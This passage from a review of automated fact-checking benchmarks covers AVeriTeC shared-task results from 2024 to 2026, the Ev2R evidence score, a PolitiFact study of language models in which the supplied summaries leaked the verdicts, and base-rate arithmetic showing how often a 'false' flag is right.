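Replacing gold evidence with retrieved evidence lowers the AVeriTeC score by 34 points but macro F1 by only 15. The AVeriTeC score falls more because retrieved evidence often fails the similarity test, which gold evidence always passes. Most of the drop in macro F1 comes from NEI claims, as it did when Pavlíček and colleagues moved from small to full evidence stores on Wikipedia. Even with gold evidence, the baseline's accuracy is 49%, below the 62% it would get by always answering "refuted".

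The search also fails often. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found useful evidence in the Google results for only 9 of 20 development claims. When they searched with the annotators' own questions, they found it for 16. Much of the difficulty is therefore working out what to ask, which the annotators could learn from the fact-checking article.

The baseline labels a claim "conflicting" whenever one answer appears to support it and another appears to refute it. Even with gold evidence, only about 10% of these verdicts are correct. The errors often occur because the baseline misclassifies background information as a refutation.

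### The 2024 contest

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first AVeriTeC contest, which drew 21 teams. The organisers added 1,215 newer test claims and supplied an evidence store with an average of 955 web documents per claim. The winning system, InFact, used GPT-4o and had an AVeriTeC score of 63%, compared with 11% for an updated baseline.

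Search substantially improved the winner's accuracy. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports label accuracy on the development set, without any evidence requirement. GPT-4o labeled 53.2% of claims correctly from memory, while InFact, which uses the same model with the evidence store, labeled 72.4% correctly. Always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%, which is higher than GPT-4o's score from memory.

The rarer labels remained difficult. InFact scored 73% on refuted claims and 64% on supported ones, but only 12% on NEI claims and 19% on conflicting ones. The average across all entries was 6% on each of these rare labels. Language models tend to choose them too often, so Papelo's team prevented its system from using them. It scored zero on both and still finished fifth, because they apply to so few claims. Such a system would be much less useful to a fact-checker than its rank suggests, because it can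 never report that the evidence is insufficient.

The evidence store made the search easier than it would be in practice, because the organisers built it partly with queries based on the gold questions and answers and added the annotators' own sources. A date-format error also let in pages published after some of the newer claims, including fact-checks of the claims themselves. InFact scored 64% on the newer claims and 61% on the older ones, which the error did not affect. One team that used Google instead of the store also did slightly better on the newer claims, so leaked evidence may not explain the whole difference.

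Human raters then examined 278 samples of the systems' evidence. Their ratings of how well it covered the gold evidence had a correlation of only 0.005 with the automatic evidence score. One system's evidence scored highly because its wording was similar to the gold evidence, even though the numbers contradicted it. The teams ranked similarly under both methods, but the score was almost useless for judging individual pieces of evidence.

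The raters also gave their own verdicts on the evidence. When they considered it insufficient, the systems had still answered "refuted" 60% of the time and "supported" 12% of the time.

### Scoring evidence that differs from the annotators'

There may be several good ways to check a claim. For example, a system could refute the claim that Anthony Fauci advised against wearing masks outdoors by showing either that someone else made the statement or that the actual statement was different. In *Ev2R* (2026), Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos propose a two-part score that can credit evidence the annotators did not choose.

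The first part uses a language model to split the retrieved evidence and the gold evidence into single facts. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the gold evidence supports, and recall is the share of gold facts that the retrieved evidence supports. The second part is a separate verdict model, which reads the claim $c$ and the retrieved evidence $\hat{E}$ and estimates the probability of the correct label $y$. The final score gives the two parts equal weight:

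$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}F_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}P(y \mid c, \hat{E})$$

Suppose a claim says that South Africans drink more than most Africans. The gold evidence is the country's rank, but a system instead finds the average consumption for South Africa and for the continent. None of the facts match, so $F_1$ is 0. If the verdict model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the evidence still scores 0.4.

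Akhtar and colleagues compared the method with older scores on AVeriTeC, FEVER and VitaminC, and it agreed best with human ratings on all three. They also altered the evidence to test the scores. A good score should barely change when they add a typo but fall when they delete an important part, and theirs did this more reliably than the older ones.

The second part could give poor evidence undeserved credit, because a verdict model can sometimes predict the label from the claim alone. Training the model partly on VitaminC's contrasting pairs should reduce this risk.

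### The contests of 2025 and 2026

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with much tighter limits. Fact-checking organisations often have little money, so each system had to run on a single graphics processor, use only models with downloadable weights and average no more than a minute per claim. The 1,000 new test claims date from 2024.

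The organisers replaced word overlap with the recall measure from *Ev2R* and required a recall above 0.5. This raised the correlation with human ratings of coverage from almost zero to about 0.40. But they left out the verdict-model part, so the contest still penalised valid evidence that differed from the annotators'. The South African evidence in the example above, for instance, would have a recall of 0 and fail.

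In 2026 the contest moved to claims that combine text and images, such as a photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six systems tested on 352 claims. The table compares the winners of all three contests.

| Contest | Test claims | Evidence threshold | Baseline | Winner | Winner on NEI | Winner on conflicting |
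|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,200, text | word overlap of 0.25 | 11% | 63% | 12% | 19% |
| 2025 | 1,000, text | recall above 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| 2026 | 352, text and images | recall of 0.3 | 11% | 55% | 0% | 29% |

The claims, the scoring and the permitted models all changed, so the fall from 63% to 33% does not show that systems got worse. When the organisers replaced the 14-billion-parameter model in the 2025 winner's system with GPT-4o, the score fell to 27%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this is only weak evidence that the size limit did not matter.

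No system in 2025 scored above 10% on either of the rare labels. The 2026 winner scored 29% on conflicting claims, or two of about seven, and 0% on about 21 NEI claims. Some of these failures may be due to inadequate evidence rather than wrong verdicts, since the AVeriTeC score depends on both. Pavlíček and colleagues measured verdicts alone, and their system was right on 65% of AVeriTeC claims with annotated evidence and 36% with the full collections.

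The evidence scores for 2026 need more caution than those for 2025. Their correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31 overall and only 0.06 for the winning team, HUMANE. That team submitted only text. Some of the gold evidence included images, but raters often considered the text sufficient.

The 2025 contest organisers also checked how much the evidence store helps. For the same 20 claims as in the 2023 test, searching Google with the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, while the full set of queries used to build the store found it for 19. A team that searches the store therefore benefits from questions that someone wrote after reading the fact-check.

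### PolitiFact claims with the verdict supplied

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information.

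When the standard models relied on memory alone, their macro F1 was about 0.1 to 0.3. The rating scale is part of the difficulty, because a model gets no credit for rating a "Mostly true" claim "True". Models trained to reason at length did little better. In the cases where they improved, the average gain was 0.06.

Web search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by 0.35 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a web page. The GPT models mostly cited reliable sources, though these leaned politically left.

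DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had summarised about 24,000 articles, and a dense search picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine of them.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The article about the claim being tested was among the first six results for 98% of claims, and usually came first, so a program that found the matching summary and copied its verdict would be right almost every time. The experiment shows that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check and report the rating, which is useful for recurring rumours, but not that it can work out a verdict from evidence, since the models did not need to.

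DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Testing this would require removing the verdicts and the fact-checker's conclusions from the summaries, leaving only the underlying evidence. The AVeriTeC baseline used roughly that kind of evidence and made many mistakes, but its model was much weaker.

Without summaries, the GPT search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% to 46% of their answers. Looking up the rating probably accounts for some of the gain from web search, but perhaps not all of it, since the search agent that Tian and colleagues tested kept most of its gain when they blocked PolitiFact.

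### Claims made after a model's training

All 15 models in that study date from 2024 or early 2025, and most of the claims are older than the models. The models' training data may therefore include some of the claims and their fact-checks. The 2025 contest has this problem too, because many teams used Qwen3, whose training data probably extends to about March 2025, after the last test claim.

HUMANE, a system in the 2026 contest, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025. Only 22 of the 352 test claims appeared after that date. HUMANE scored 53% on the 330 older claims and 73% on the newer ones. Five of the other six systems, counting the baseline, also did better on the newer claims. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

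If HUMANE's score came mostly from memory, it should have dropped on the newer claims, but it appeared to rise, to 73%. There were only 22 of these claims, so the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 87% and the rise could be chance. The newer claims may also be easier for reasons unrelated to their date. The evidence store still included the annotators' sources, so the result does not show how well HUMANE would check a rumour on the day it appears.

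### How often a flag is right

"Refuted" verdicts become less reliable when most of the claims checked are true. In an invented example, a platform checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The system flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| True claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **1,140** | **8,860** | **10,000** |

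Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are correct. The system is still 89.8% accurate overall, but a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is false and the system flags a share $t$ of the false claims and a share $f$ of the true ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 62% of the claims were false, as in AVeriTeC's original test set, 93% of the same system's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct on the platform, it could flag at most about 1.6% of true claims, assuming it still caught 160 of the false ones.

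A platform could reduce the problem by checking only posts that people have reported or that are spreading unusually fast, because a larger share of those may be false. It could also have a person review flagged posts before labelling them. The AVeriTeC contest organisers warn against using their data to build fully automated moderation systems, partly because the labels reflect the evidence and biases of particular annotators and journalists.

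### How readers respond to wrong verdicts

The harm from a wrong flag depends on whether readers believe it. DeVerna, Yan and two colleagues studied this in an experiment published in 2024. In their summary of the evidence, inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging news headlines.

In the invented example, the platform would put 980 wrong labels on true claims and 160 right labels on false ones. If $b$ is the average benefit of a right label and $h$ the average harm of a wrong one, the labels help overall only if

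$$160\,b > 980\,h,$$

which means that a right label must do more than six times as much good as a wrong label does harm. Accuracy on AVeriTeC or PolitiFact claims cannot settle whether that is so. Neither the contests nor the 2025 PolitiFact study measured what readers believed or shared after seeing a verdict.
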